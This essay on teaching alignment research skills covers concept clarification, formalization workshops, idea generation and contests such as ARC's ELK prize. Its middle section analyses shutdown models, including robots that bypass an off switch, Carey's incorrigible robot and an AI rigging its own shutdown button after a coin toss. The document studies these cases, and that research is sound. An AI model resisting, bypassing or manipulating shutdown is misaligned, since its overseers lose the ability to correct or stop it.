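An intermediate test would use concepts that are settled but new to the participants. Experimenters could take people who have never studied infinity, have half of them practise asking for examples and types, and then give everyone the puzzle about subtracting infinity. Judges could tell whether a participant had found the flaw, since mathematicians know where it is.

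For an open concept, experimenters could give trained and untrained pairs a list of unfamiliar systems and ask each person separately which ones are optimizers, and in what sense. More agreement within the trained pairs would suggest that partners had come to mean the same thing by the word, although two people can agree on a bad boundary for a concept. *MATS Models* reports no comparison of either kind. Even a good test could underrate a skilled person. Soares thinks that some confusions cannot be cleared up until others have been, so a participant might fail because the concept they need does not exist yet.

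## Turning an intuition into mathematics

Demski's distinction between selection and control was useful without any formulas. Other questions are harder to settle in words because the answer depends on several quantities at once. For example, an AI that is unsure what people want may or may not let them switch it off, depending on how unsure it is, how often people make mistakes, and how much is at stake. Formalization lets a researcher write these quantities down and work out how they trade off.

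### The conjecture workshop

Wentworth teaches formalization in pairs. One person starts with an intuitive argument and tries to turn it into a conjecture, a mathematical statement that someone could try to prove. The other person is the facilitator and keeps interrupting with questions. *MATS Models* gives some "very loose" steps, which Wentworth illustrates by planning a party:

1. Tell a concrete story. He wants ten people, who could all be doing completely different things, to be in one room on one particular night.
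2. Make a concrete claim. He has to send all ten the same time and place, because if half of them get a different invitation, the party won't happen.
3. State the claim generally. To steer part of the world into a small set of possible outcomes, a system's actions must consistently "point in the same direction".
4. Find the formal properties. The pair decides what kind of mathematical object each thing is, and what exactly the claim says about it.
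5. Wiggle. The pair checks that the mathematics can vary in the same ways as the example.

For step 4, Wentworth drafts a score, E[log P′(X)]. Here X is the state of the world, and P′ gives the probability of each state in worlds where the party succeeds. An outcome scores well if it is typical of those worlds. The draft requires many of his actions to pick outcomes that score near the top. If anything is still vague, the pair goes back to step 1.

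The wiggle check comes from school geometry. If you drag one corner of a triangle, the angles change but still add up to 180 degrees. Seeing what can change and what can't is often the key to a proof. The party can likewise move from Friday to Saturday if all ten invitations change together, but one invitation can't change alone.

The draft score might not capture this. Suppose P′ counts a party on either night as a success. An invitation for either night is then typical of a successful party. If we score each invitation separately, five for Friday and five for Saturday will all pass, but the party will fail because the guests are split between the two nights. The score therefore needs to evaluate all ten invitations together.

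### A definition is not yet a claim

The workshop went badly for Rohan's cohort. In a comment on *Content and Takeaways from SERI MATS Training Program with John Wentworth*, Wentworth wrote that it was the only workshop where he had "qualitatively messed up the implementation". He had run it before with people selected differently, and this cohort needed different help. Many participants operationalized an intuitive concept and stopped there. A conjecture usually needs some properties that we assume and others that we derive from them. These participants never got to the properties to derive, so they had nothing to prove.

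In geometry, "A triangle is isosceles if two of its sides are equal" is a definition, while "If two sides of a triangle are equal, then two of its angles are equal" is a claim. In the party example, a formula for actions that point in the same direction is only a definition. To get a claim, we could assume that a system reliably reaches a small set of outcomes and try to derive that many of its actions point in the same direction.

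Other people can look for counterexamples to a claim like this. For example, the host could phone a party planner and leave everything to them. The host would then do all of their steering with one action, so the conjecture needs another assumption or a weaker conclusion. Nobody could have raised this objection if they had been given only the definition.

The earlier exercises that week may have contributed to the problem, because they mostly practised definitions. In the boundaries exercise on the first day, participants read a post by Andrew Critch, who argues that utility theory is missing the concept of a boundary, such as the one around an agent. Groups of two or three then spent about ten minutes writing a mathematical definition of a boundary. It had to be precise, assume as little as possible, and keep the properties that make the concept useful. Everyone then tried to sharpen one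 group's definition or find outright mistakes in it. That definition relied on the idea of power or control, so they had to define that as well.

Participants didn't consider consequences until the last part of the exercise, when they looked at what their definition implied for "boxed" AI, which interacts with the world only through specified channels, and what would go wrong for someone who relied heavily on the definition. None of them thought they had found the right definition.

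On the third day they practised the degrees-of-freedom check on definitions of this kind, asking what could change without affecting the properties of the thing being defined. Suppose a group had defined a person's boundary as their skin. A thief who empties your bank account from another country has arguably crossed a boundary without touching your skin, so the definition would be too narrow for that use of the word.

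Rohan found the boundaries exercise very useful and was surprised by how easily interesting ideas came. He found the conjecture workshop on the fourth day "really exciting", but he couldn't quickly think of a conjecture that suited the exercise, so he used a statement that didn't really make sense. He thought finding a suitable one was a challenge in its own right. This is one participant's experience, but it fits Wentworth's diagnosis.

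### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turns an intuition into a theorem. It starts from the worry that an AI with almost any goal has a reason to avoid shutdown. As Stuart Russell, a co-author, puts it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. The intuition is that an AI that is unsure what people want has a reason to leave its off switch alone, because someone reaching for the switch is evidence that the AI was about to do something bad.

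The game has two players, a robot and a human. The robot is considering an action worth U to the human. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human's decision.

| Robot's choice | Payoff if the human presses the switch | Payoff if the human does not |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once, bypassing the switch | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Propose the action and wait | 0 | U |

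Both players receive the same payoff, because the robot's goal is to benefit the human. The human knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. In the simplest version, the human always stops the action if U is negative and otherwise lets it go ahead.

Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Its options are worth:

- acting at once: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2;
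- switching itself off: 0;
- waiting: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

Waiting is best because the human stops the action exactly when it would do harm. Compared with acting, waiting replaces every harmful outcome with zero and keeps the good ones, which here gains 0.4 × 10 = 4. Compared with switching off, waiting keeps all the good outcomes, which gains 0.6 × 10 = 6. Neither gain can be negative, whatever the robot believes, so waiting is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. Even if the robot is 99% sure that the action is good, waiting is worth 9.9 and acting 9.8.

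The theorem requires the human's choice to depend on U. If lightning triggered the switch at random, it would be as likely to stop a good action as a bad one, and waiting could never beat the better of the other two options.

People also make mistakes, so suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, for good and bad actions alike. The robot gets +10 only if the action is good and she allows it, and −10 only if it is bad and she allows it. Waiting is worth 0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e. This is more than 2, the value of acting, only when e is below 0.4. If the human errs more often than that, the robot does better by bypassing her.

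More generally, if the robot thinks the action is good with probability p, waiting is worth 10(p − e) and acting is worth 10(2p − 1). With equal stakes on both sides, waiting is therefore better only when the human's error rate, e, is lower than the robot's chance of being wrong, 1 − p. A robot that is 99% sure will wait only for a human who errs less than 1% of the time. That can be acceptable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and it would be irresponsible for the car to offer the toddler an off switch.

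A fixed error rate is crude, since people usually take more care when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore let the probability of approval be 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means a more erratic human. With β = 10, she errs about 27% of the time when the action is worth +10 or −10, but only about 5% of the time when it is worth +30 or −30. They also assume that the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting over the best alternative is then:

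σ² × (average rate at which approval rises with U) − |μ| × (probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess)

The robot has more reason to wait when it is uncertain, and less when it has a strong opinion about the action. But designers can't simply make the robot as uncertain as possible, because an underconfident robot is ineffective. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls the bell curve and this model of human error typically unrealistic. It works out the robot's choice for any beliefs and any pattern of error, and finds that the choice depends on only five statistics.

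The game shows that formalization involves several sub-skills: choosing the mathematical objects, choosing the assumptions, proving a result, and checking it against the original intuition. Later work on shutdown shows how each can go wrong.

### Choosing the objects

The typical mistake in choosing mathematical objects is to leave out the feature that caused the worry. In the off-switch game, the human knows everything the robot knows, and more. But people worry about shutdown mainly because a powerful AI might know things they don't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives each player its own partial view of the situation.

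In their example, an AI has some code that might delete a person's unwanted files. The person knows whether their operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the AI knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks first, the person learns nothing about the code from being asked. On version 1.0, running the code is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 on average, so they refuse and get 0. On version 2.0, running it is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = 2 on average, so they agree. The average over both versions is (0 + 2)/2 = 1.

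The players can do better if the AI asks only about modern code and runs legacy code without asking. The person still refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0. The four cases are now worth 3, −1, 0 and 5, for an average of 1.75. So the best plan has the AI bypass a perfectly rational person half the time, even though both want the same thing.

Garber and colleagues also prove that if one player knows everything the other knows, that player can make every decision without loss. But they construct cases where giving the human more information makes the AI defer less, the opposite of what one might expect from that proof.

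In the model, the AI shares the person's goal by assumption, so when it bypasses the person, it does so for their benefit. This may not count as a failure, but there is no longer a theorem guaranteeing that the AI will always ask first. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) addresses the problem by adapting this version of the game to find a small set of goals that guarantees an AI accepts correction.

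A more rigorous model can also leave out the idea it was meant to capture. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) discusses an earlier attempt to make the off-switch game more rigorous using game theory, and objects that the robot in it never learns the human's preferences. The paper instead uses a signalling game, in which one player's move can reveal what that player privately knows.

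### Choosing the assumptions

A researcher can easily assume away the problem they set out to study. The robot in the off-switch game may not know what the human wants, but the right answer is among the possibilities it considers, and its goal is already to serve her. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that getting an AI to optimize for a person's utility is itself a difficult open problem.

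Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues had already argued in *Corrigibility* (2015) that uncertainty about goals would not be enough to make an AI accept correction. Suppose programmers tell an AI to maximize the internal satisfaction of all humans, and expect to correct it by expressing dissatisfaction. The AI would have a reason to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. It would be uncertain about how to satisfy people, but not about the goal of maximizing internal satisfaction, which is what the programmers got wrong.

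Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) makes a similar objection using a numerical example. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is the framework behind the off-switch game, in which a robot learns what a person values from the person's behaviour. In Carey's example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and the human knows which value is correct. But in 10% of cases a programmer has got a sign wrong in the robot's reward function, so the robot thinks the risky action is worth either 2 or +54 and will take it whatever the human says.

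In half of the faulty cases, or 5% of all cases, the human loses 50. That lowers her average payoff by 2.5, and since she can never gain more than 2, no strategy gives her a positive average. Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty robot has no incentive to obey it.

Carey then hard-codes the robot to obey the command. The human can now ask for the safe action and order the robot to shut down if it heads for the risky one. The human gets 1 from a working robot and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But the loss returns if the faulty robot can find a route that avoids the button. Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on weaker assumptions, such as one small, verified module working correctly, rather than on all of the robot's beliefs and values being free of errors.

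*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) questions a different assumption, that the robot can read the human's wishes perfectly. A robot is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. It thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average. Asking her first is worth slightly more, 40.5, if her answer is always accurate. If her answer is misleading with probability ε, perhaps because she is deceiving herself, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε. The robot therefore books without asking if ε is above about 1.2%.

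This robot is 90% sure that Alice wants the hotel, so the rule from the ±10 example would allow an error rate of 10%. The threshold is lower here because Alice loses 45 on average from a wrong refusal but only 5 from a wrong approval.

Neth also separates deferring from learning, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had treated as closely analogous. A robot that listens without deferring can still ignore what it hears. If Alice's answers are misleading 2% of the time, the robot would be willing to hear her answer but would book the hotel whatever she said. Neth thinks proofs of this kind face a general dilemma. Strong assumptions give interesting guarantees that may not apply to real AI systems, while weak assumptions apply more widely but prove little.

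Some theorems have the opposite conclusion from the off-switch game. *The shutdown problem* is about designing agents that shut down when someone presses a button, don't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. Thornley proves from six assumptions that an agent will reliably prevent the pressing if it prefers the outcome it expects when the button stays unpressed. One assumption is that the agent doesn't care whether it has interfered with the button, apart from the effects of interfering.

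Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that nobody in this model asks the agent to shut down. A dog would rather eat something disgusting than not eat it, but will still drop it when its owner says so. Likewise, an urgent request to stop is evidence that carrying on could be catastrophic, and an agent that takes this into account may prefer to shut down. An agent that cares about people's wishes would also mind having defied them. Thorstad accepts that this objection fails for agents that are badly confused about human preferences or largely unconcerned with them, but thinks that anyone who expects such agents needs to argue for that expectation.

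One model predicts that the agent will leave the button alone, and the other predicts that it will interfere. Both proofs can be correct, because the models make different assumptions about whether the agent treats what people do as evidence about what is good. More mathematics will not show which assumption fits the AI systems people will build.

### Proving, and checking the result

Proving is the part of this work where mistakes are easiest to find, because whether a step is valid doesn't depend on who reads it. The main proofs about the off-switch game are also only a few lines long. It is worse to prove something correctly and misinterpret the result than to make an incorrect step. Soares and colleagues nearly misinterpreted one of their own proposals this way, but caught the mistake by working through an example.

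The 2015 paper "Corrigibility" considers an AI that normally pursues one goal but switches to a shutdown goal when someone presses a button. The AI has a reason to prevent the press if it expects less utility from shutting down, and a reason to cause it if it expects more. The paper therefore adds a correction that makes the AI's expected utility the same either way. It proves that the AI would then never give up any utility, however little, just to change the probability that someone presses the button. This seems to remove every reason to interfere.

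They then tried a coin toss. The AI gets 10 if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so if it only watches, it expects 5. But the AI could also build a small arm that presses its shutdown button when the coin lands tails. The correction always gives the AI what it would expect if the button stayed unpressed. With the arm in place, the button stays unpressed only after heads, so the AI expects 10 whatever happens. It therefore builds the arm and manipulates its own shutdown button.

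The theorem is still true. It rules out sacrificing anything to change how likely a press is, but the arm changes which outcomes go with an unpressed button. A wiggle check could find this degree of freedom if someone thought of adding a coin. Soares and colleagues also found that the AI would not accept even the slightest inconvenience to ensure that machines it builds obey shutdown commands.

Measurements need the same check. Thorstad discusses a training method by Cullen and colleagues that makes agents neutral about how long an episode lasts, so that they have no reason to resist shutdown. In their tests, agents collect coins on a grid, and usefulness is measured by comparing the coins an agent collects with the most it could have collected in an episode of the same length. In Thorstad's example, an agent can extend an episode from two steps to five, which gives it time to collect both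 coins on the grid. A neutral agent sometimes picks the short episode and so collects fewer coins overall, yet it still gets the maximum score for usefulness. Adding more coins that can be reached only in a long episode makes the loss arbitrarily large. Cullen and colleagues know about this gap. Their design also relies on the agent ignoring length to make it safe, so the example shows a drawback of the method and not simply a mistake in the measure.

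### Which parts has anyone taught?

Alan Schoenfeld ran the best-known experiments on teaching mathematical problem solving. The mathematician George Pólya had recommended general strategies such as drawing a diagram or trying a simpler case first, and Schoenfeld tested whether teaching such strategies explicitly helps. In a 1979 experiment, seven university students worked on the same problems for the same amount of time. Four of them also received a list of five strategies and saw how each one applied. Those four did better on similar problems afterwards, though the sample was very small.

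In 1982 he compared 11 students on his month-long problem-solving course with eight who took a programming course instead. The problem-solving students improved more. They also began to group problems more by their underlying mathematics and less by superficial features, as experts do.

Schoenfeld also recorded students working on unfamiliar problems. In more than 60% of attempts, they read the problem, quickly chose an approach and stuck with it until they ran out of time. In his courses he kept asking students what exactly they were doing, why they were doing it, and how it would help. Afterwards, fewer than 20% of attempts followed that pattern.

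Hodds, Alcock and Inglis (2014) briefly trained undergraduates to explain each line of a proof to themselves as they read. The trained students understood proofs better than untrained ones, and still had an advantage about three weeks later.

These studies support teaching people to solve set problems, monitor their own progress and understand proofs, but their subjects were mathematics students, not alignment researchers. The studies also leave out much of what went wrong in the shutdown models, because Schoenfeld's problems had known answers and someone else had already chosen their objects and assumptions. Asking "How does this help?" can stop a student from wasting twenty minutes on a hopeless calculation, but noticing that a theorem about buttons leaves out the coin is a different skill. The evidence from alignment on choosing objects, choosing assumptions and checking the result against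 the intuition is mostly Rohan's and Wentworth's reports of how the exercises went.

The mathematician Terence Tao describes a longer path, in which students begin in a "pre-rigorous" stage, relying on examples and informal intuition. In the "rigorous" stage, which usually lasts until the early years of graduate school, they learn to work with precise definitions and proofs. In the "post-rigorous" stage they return to intuition, but can now turn an intuitive argument into a proof when they need to. Tao describes how mathematicians typically develop, and he did not test a teaching method. But if he is right, the conjecture workshop asks people to do in about an hour something that mathematicians learn over years, and it should work much better for people who have completed the rigorous stage. Wentworth's experience with two differently selected groups is compatible with this, although he doesn't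 say how much mathematics either group knew.

The off-switch game could help test the sub-skills that nobody has tested, because critics have spent years identifying what it omits. Students could read the original theorem and list the assumptions that, if false, would give the robot a reason to bypass its switch. Graders could then compare their lists with the published objections and results. *Human Control* (2023) proves that an AI of this kind shuts down whenever a vigilant human would ask it to, under four conditions, including that the human never requests shutdown unnecessarily and that the AI knows what the human has observed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves noted that the robot in their model can learn about U only from the human's decision. With other sources of information, it might disable the switch, learn more, and then decide for itself. Students who had already read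 the critics would need a less famous model.

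## Producing new proposals

Even a complete list of what the off-switch game leaves out does not provide a safer way to build an AI. Researchers still have to think of one, and they rarely record how they do that. In *How to do conceptual research*, Chi (2024) asked Caspar Oesterheld, who works on decision theory and on bargaining between AI systems, how he had arrived at several of his ideas. He gave a detailed account, in which three of the ideas came about in quite different ways.

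### Going back to a stuck argument

Designers give an AI a surrogate goal by making it care about something whose loss would do no harm, such as a worthless statue, as much as it cares about its owner's house, so that a blackmailer will threaten the statue instead. The blackmailer is no worse off as long as the AI gives in as often as before, and if negotiations fail, the blackmailer burns the statue rather than the house.

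Before he had this idea, Oesterheld had spent the equivalent of about six months of full-time work, over two years, on a bargaining problem between two factions with access to powerful AI. He spent much of that time on narrow projects, such as modelling how moral advocacy in China might affect future bargaining problems. On most days he also thought about bargaining in general, on walks or in discussions, which took at least a tenth of his research time.

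The idea of "safe Pareto improvements", or changes that leave no party worse off, began in a conversation between Oesterheld and Tobias Baumann. They were repeating a familiar argument, that designers could give an AI values that help it in bargaining, but that this seems like just another form of aggressive bargaining. This time Oesterheld wondered whether designers could change the AI's values in a way that was not so bad for the other side. He then looked for the general principle behind such a change, which led to a paper on the idea with Vincent Conitzer.

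Oesterheld thinks it is normal to keep returning to the same argument for months or years. People usually do so because they think they have a new angle, which is usually wrong. But he would have missed surrogate goals if he had refused to reconsider familiar arguments. A researcher could imitate this by writing down the steps of the argument and questioning a different one on each return. For surrogate goals, the step to question was the assumption that a change that helps one side must hurt the other.

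He also values the narrow projects. He told Chi that thinking about a field only at a very high level is probably fruitless, and that "you have to pass the time somehow". But he warns that people can waste a lot of time on technical questions that have little to do with anything.

### Combining known ideas

Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) is based on the idea that a big enough universe contains distant agents who reason much as you do, so your decision to cooperate is evidence that they will too. That may give you a reason to promote their values alongside your own, even though you can never communicate with them.

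Oesterheld had this idea within about a day of a call with two people from the Foundational Research Institute. They had talked about how two agents' decisions can be linked even when neither agent can affect the other, but not about ECL. He had read a fair amount about decision theory and AI without studying either deeply. However, he already had three other ideas in mind. People around him were discussing the consequences of a very large universe. He took it for granted that intelligent agents can have almost any values. And he was used to showing in theoretical computer science that seemingly different problems are the same, which made it easy to imagine very different agents facing equivalent choices.

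He tentatively suggests that someone needed to have exactly these ideas in mind together and then see that the combination mattered. If so, a teacher could encourage such insights by having students read across several fields, but could not plan when they would occur.

The report on ECL took another two years. Oesterheld wrote an outline fairly early and did most of the research to fill it in. He thinks he could have finished about six months sooner, and in hindsight he would have spent less time on technical sub-questions.

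### Extending a borrowed method

In a decision auction, advisers bid for a stake in how a decision turns out, and the highest bidder chooses the action. The winner profits only if that action goes well, so bidders have a reason to bid what they expect their best action to achieve.

Oesterheld reached this idea by searching for it. He wanted to build an agent with limited computing power that follows evidential decision theory (EDT), which means choosing the action it expects to go best, given that it takes that action. Chi's summary of the search, which it calls highly idealized, goes roughly like this:

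1. Logical induction, MIRI's method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, looked close to what he needed. Its creators said it did not work well for building an EDT agent, so he asked whether he could extend it.
2. The method works like a prediction market, so he read about prediction markets. An economics-style paper described essentially the same difficulty, which suggested that he was looking in the right place.
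3. A paper by Yiling Chen and colleagues had a useful formal model of advisers who make predictions and recommendations. But their solution sometimes picks actions at random, which ruled it out for an EDT agent.
4. He asked how to adapt the model, and his work on this with Conitzer led to decision auctions. He later used them in a theory of rational agents with limited computing power, together with Abram Demski.

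Suppose an adviser wants you to take the train. She can claim that driving would take nine hours, and if you believe her, you will never find out that she was wrong. If you sometimes chose at random, you would catch her, but you would also sometimes take the option you expect to be worse. In a decision auction, she gains nothing by lying about the drive, because she is paid according to how the chosen journey goes.

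This route looks like the easiest to teach, since a student can ask the same questions about another problem: which existing method comes closest, what it can't do, who else has met that obstacle, and which part of their solution fails here. The same kind of borrowing can also produce arguments. Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow won one of the two $50,000 first prizes in a contest on AI worldviews (Open Philanthropy, 2023) with an argument based on a standard idea from finance. If investors expected AI to transform the economy or kill everyone soon, they would have less reason to save, and long-term interest rates should be higher than they were.

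All three routes come from one successful person's memory. Chi chose Oesterheld because of ideas that worked out, and there is no matching record of people who spent six months in a loop and found nothing. Oesterheld also finds ECL so obvious now that he can hardly imagine not having thought of it, so it is hard for him to say what made it possible. And since he took all three routes himself, we can't use his account to separate the value of a route from his own ability.

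### Exercises for generating ideas

Wentworth's "giant text file" exercise is meant to collect raw material for new ideas. In *MATS Models*, he asks participants to open a blank document and write down everything they can think of about the systems produced in complex environments by selection processes such as evolution or neural-network training. They include hunches, conjectures, possible experiments and where each idea came from, and pay particular attention to anything that might reveal the systems' internal structure. He asks them to work fast, accept mistakes, and hold off on proposing solutions or trying to connect everything to alignment.

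For example, someone might write that evolved bodies have separate organs, that large companies have departments, and that trained networks sometimes have parts with distinct jobs. Together these observations raise the question of when selection produces separate parts, though none of them is a proposal. Participants then use the text file in other exercises. It may help them combine ideas because it puts thoughts from different subjects on the same page. Wentworth reports favourable reactions to his workshops as a whole, but no results for the text file itself.

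Wentworth also recommends practising on problems that nobody has solved. He spent at least a month each on several of these, including factoring large numbers quickly and the Collatz conjecture, a question about whole numbers. People have to try to solve the problem outright, because that forces them to look for an insight that the standard tools don't provide. He expects them to learn habits such as guessing the result before a long calculation and finding early feedback. His advice is based on his own experience, and most people who follow it won't solve their problem in the month.

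### The ELK prize

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) set many people the same problem. Its *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered money for strategies that train an AI to report what it knows. A proposal could win $5,000 if it handled every counterexample ARC had described. It could win $50,000 if ARC had not considered it before and it either seemed promising enough or took a new idea to break.

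ARC received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, along with 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each. The awards totalled $274,000, and the 32 prizes averaged just under $8,000. Nobody won $50,000. ARC did not publish the share of proposals that were new. It said "several" contained perspectives, tricks or counterexamples it had not seen, but most explored approaches it had also considered. Nine main strategies and a few smaller ones covered about 90% of the submissions.

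In many of these strategies, the entrant seems to start by looking for a difference between the honest direct translator and the human simulator, and then builds a reward or penalty around it.

| Difference between the two reporters | Resulting proposal |
|---|---|
| The simulator must contain a model of a person. | Penalize reporters that would help another AI predict people. |
| The translator gives a simple, useful account of what the predictor knows. | Reward answers that help another AI with some task. |
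| The simulator's answers can change abruptly. | Penalize large changes in the answers when the world changes only slightly. |
| The simulator needs only the observations. | Limit which parts of the predictor the reporter can use. |

The penalty for abrupt changes, for example, comes from imagining a robber who holds up a screen showing the diamond while stealing it. The robber raises the screen faster on each attempt, taking one second, then half a second, then a quarter. On the tenth attempt, the screen goes up between two frames of the video. The ninth and tenth robberies are almost identical, so the translator gives almost the same answers about both, but the simulator's answer suddenly changes from "the diamond is gone" to "the diamond is safe."

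ARC's counterexample is a predictor that stores its knowledge as sentences. Inserting the word "not" into a sentence changes the predictor very little, but the sentence can then describe a completely different world. The honest reporter's answers would change abruptly too, so the penalty would wrongly apply to the honest reporter.

The entrants may have converged partly because ARC's report framed the problem as a contest between these two reporters, which leads readers who accept that framing to look for ways to tell them apart. ARC's standard of novelty was also strict. Mark Xu of ARC wrote in the comments that the team had spent about nine months on the problem, so an entrant could independently come up with an approach ARC had already considered.

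ARC published no data on how experienced the entrants were. In the first round, 25 people sent in 30 proposals, and ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* lists eight names, one of them twice. Holden Karnofsky's proposals would have won $15,000 if he had not been on ARC's board. He said he had almost no formal technical education, but he had talked about AI safety a great deal, including with the head of ARC. He estimated that he spent 20 to 30 hours on the contest, and he did not think his proposals made substantive progress on alignment. His case suggests that someone without training in machine learning can write a proposal good enough for a prize, though he was not a typical beginner.

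Credit for an idea can be hard to assign to one person. In a comment under ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, someone who had won money for an earlier proposal estimated that he would have been half as likely to have the idea if he hadn't read a comment by Scott Viteri. He suggested giving Viteri 25% of the prize, based on the Shapley value, which averages what each person adds across every order in which they could have joined. If the winner comes first, he contributes 0.5 and Viteri adds 0.5. If Viteri comes first, he contributes 0 and the winner adds 1. The averages are 0.75 for the winner and 0.25 for Viteri.

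The prize is useful as an experiment because everyone worked on the same problem. But the entrants were self-selected, and ARC had no comparison group. ARC also acknowledged that it made many fuzzy judgement calls and applied slightly inconsistent standards in the two halves of the contest. A major purpose of the prize was to help people understand the problem well enough to start contributing, but the published results do not include how many went on to do so.

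### Other contests

An earlier competition, the AI Alignment Prize, attracted over 40 entries in two months. In *From Announcement*, Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano named six winners, who shared $15,000. One winner of a later round, a student, spent 5 to 10 hours a week on his project over a few months. As with ECL, having the core idea took only a small part of that time, in his case less than an hour. When a critic then pointed out a serious flaw, the student took about five hours to find a way round it and another eight to formalize and write up the answer.

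In 2023, AI Alignment Awards gave out seven final prizes in a contest that drew 118 submissions on two problems. The problems were shutdown and goal misgeneralization, where an AI stays competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. The contest required no experience in AI safety and offered up to $100,000 for exceptional work, but the largest prize awarded was $16,000.

Thornley won that prize for his theorems about shutdown and a proposal he derived from them. Any solution has to break at least one of the theorems' assumptions, so Thornley asked of each one whether designers could build an agent that breaks it and whether this would help. He chose to give up completeness, which implies that if an agent has no preference between two options, it will prefer either one once that option is slightly improved. People often violate this. Someone torn between two careers may stay torn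 when one of them offers an extra £100 a year. Thornley proposed training agents to be torn in the same way between earlier and later shutdown. Students could practise this method on any published impossibility theorem.

The other prizes did not all reward promising new proposals. Maximilian Snyder won $11,000 for an impossibility proof. Wentworth, one of the judges, wrote that Thane Ruthenis's proposal wasn't particularly promising but showed an unusually strong grasp of one part of the problem. He found another winner's idea new and interesting but thought it had little technical development.

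ARC's latest contest replaces much of this judgement with a score. Contestants write a program that estimates the average output of a neural network with random weights, and ARC measures its error within a computing budget. ARC encourages contestants to use language models. In the warm-up round, the best programs appeared to be variants of a method ARC had already published, combined with learned networks. ARC then made the target networks deeper, expecting this to favour approaches that went further. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reports that the best methods instead tended to be variations on sampling, which means running the network on many inputs and averaging the results.

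A better score therefore need not come from a new kind of idea. ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) describes a separate prize for the method that most improves ARC's understanding, regardless of who or what produced it. A winning entry could provide little evidence of the contestant's own ability to generate ideas.

### What creativity training improves

Research on creativity training has the comparison groups that these contests lack, though its participants were not alignment researchers. Scott, Leritz and Mumford (2004), in *The Effectiveness of Creativity Training*, pooled 70 studies and found an average gain of 0.68 standard deviations. The gain depended heavily on what the studies measured:

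| Outcome | Average gain, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Solving problems creatively | 0.84 |
| Divergent thinking (giving many varied answers to an open question) | 0.75 |
| Creative performance, such as the quality of things people make | 0.35 |
| Attitudes and behaviour | 0.24 |

*Creativity Enhancement Methods for Adults* (Haase, Hanel and Gronau, 2023) combined 332 results from 12 kinds of intervention. The average gain was 0.53 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.61), which puts about 70% of treated participants above the average untreated one. Complex training courses did better, at 0.66, while drugs had almost no effect. The results varied so much that researchers can expect an occasional negative one.

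Haase and colleagues found no evidence of publication bias, but Sio and Lortie-Forgues did, and correcting for it lowered their estimate from 0.53 to about 0.3. Their analysis deserves more weight on this point because it included 48 unpublished studies and corrected for bias in several ways. A gain of 0.3 would put about 62% of trained people above the untrained average. If bias inflated the 2004 figure for creative performance by the same proportion, the real gain there would be about 0.2.

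### From listing ideas to proposing research

A common test of divergent thinking gives people a few minutes to list unusual uses for a brick. They score well by giving many answers, varied answers, or answers that few others give. Students in creativity courses often practise similar tasks, so part of the improvement in their scores may come from learning how to do the test.

A research proposal also has to work. Someone could list twenty ways to collect better training data for ELK, but ARC suspected that better data alone would not solve the problem, and one counterexample might rule out all twenty. A rare answer can fail just as easily, and the proposal that works might be one that several people thought of but only one of them developed properly.

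The brick task also requires only everyday knowledge, whereas an ELK entrant had to keep nine features of ARC's counterexamples in mind. A test that lasts a few minutes does not measure whether someone returns to an argument after six months or reads the literature on prediction markets. Scott and colleagues found that the more successful courses tended to use realistic exercises from the relevant field, which is a reason to practise on alignment problems instead of tasks like the brick one.

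Organizers of a contest like ARC's could test such an exercise directly. They could randomly assign half the entrants to do it before starting, then have judges who don't know which entrants did it decide which proposals need a new counterexample. But the contest would need to be large. With 197 proposals and a success rate of about one in six, organizers could reliably detect the exercise's effect only if it roughly doubled the success rate.

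## Finding flaws in proposals

ARC usually replied to ELK proposals with a counterexample. Some researchers have broken this kind of critique into steps that other people can practise, though it can look like a matter of being clever or suspicious.

### The research cycle and the two cameras

Mark Xu's guide, *How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective*, divides theoretical work into four modes. In the last mode, after stating an algorithm for some simple cases, the researcher searches for failures. Finding one often gives the researcher a clearer idea of what they wanted, which sends them back to the first mode.

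Xu recommends starting with "potshots", his term for trying a few algorithms on the real problem. The problem may turn out to be easy, and if it isn't, the failures show what makes it hard. He counts most of the proposals in the ELK report as potshots. But nobody can work out exactly what an algorithm would do to a large trained network, so critics end up arguing about which stories are plausible, whereas in a simple case they can check what the algorithm does.

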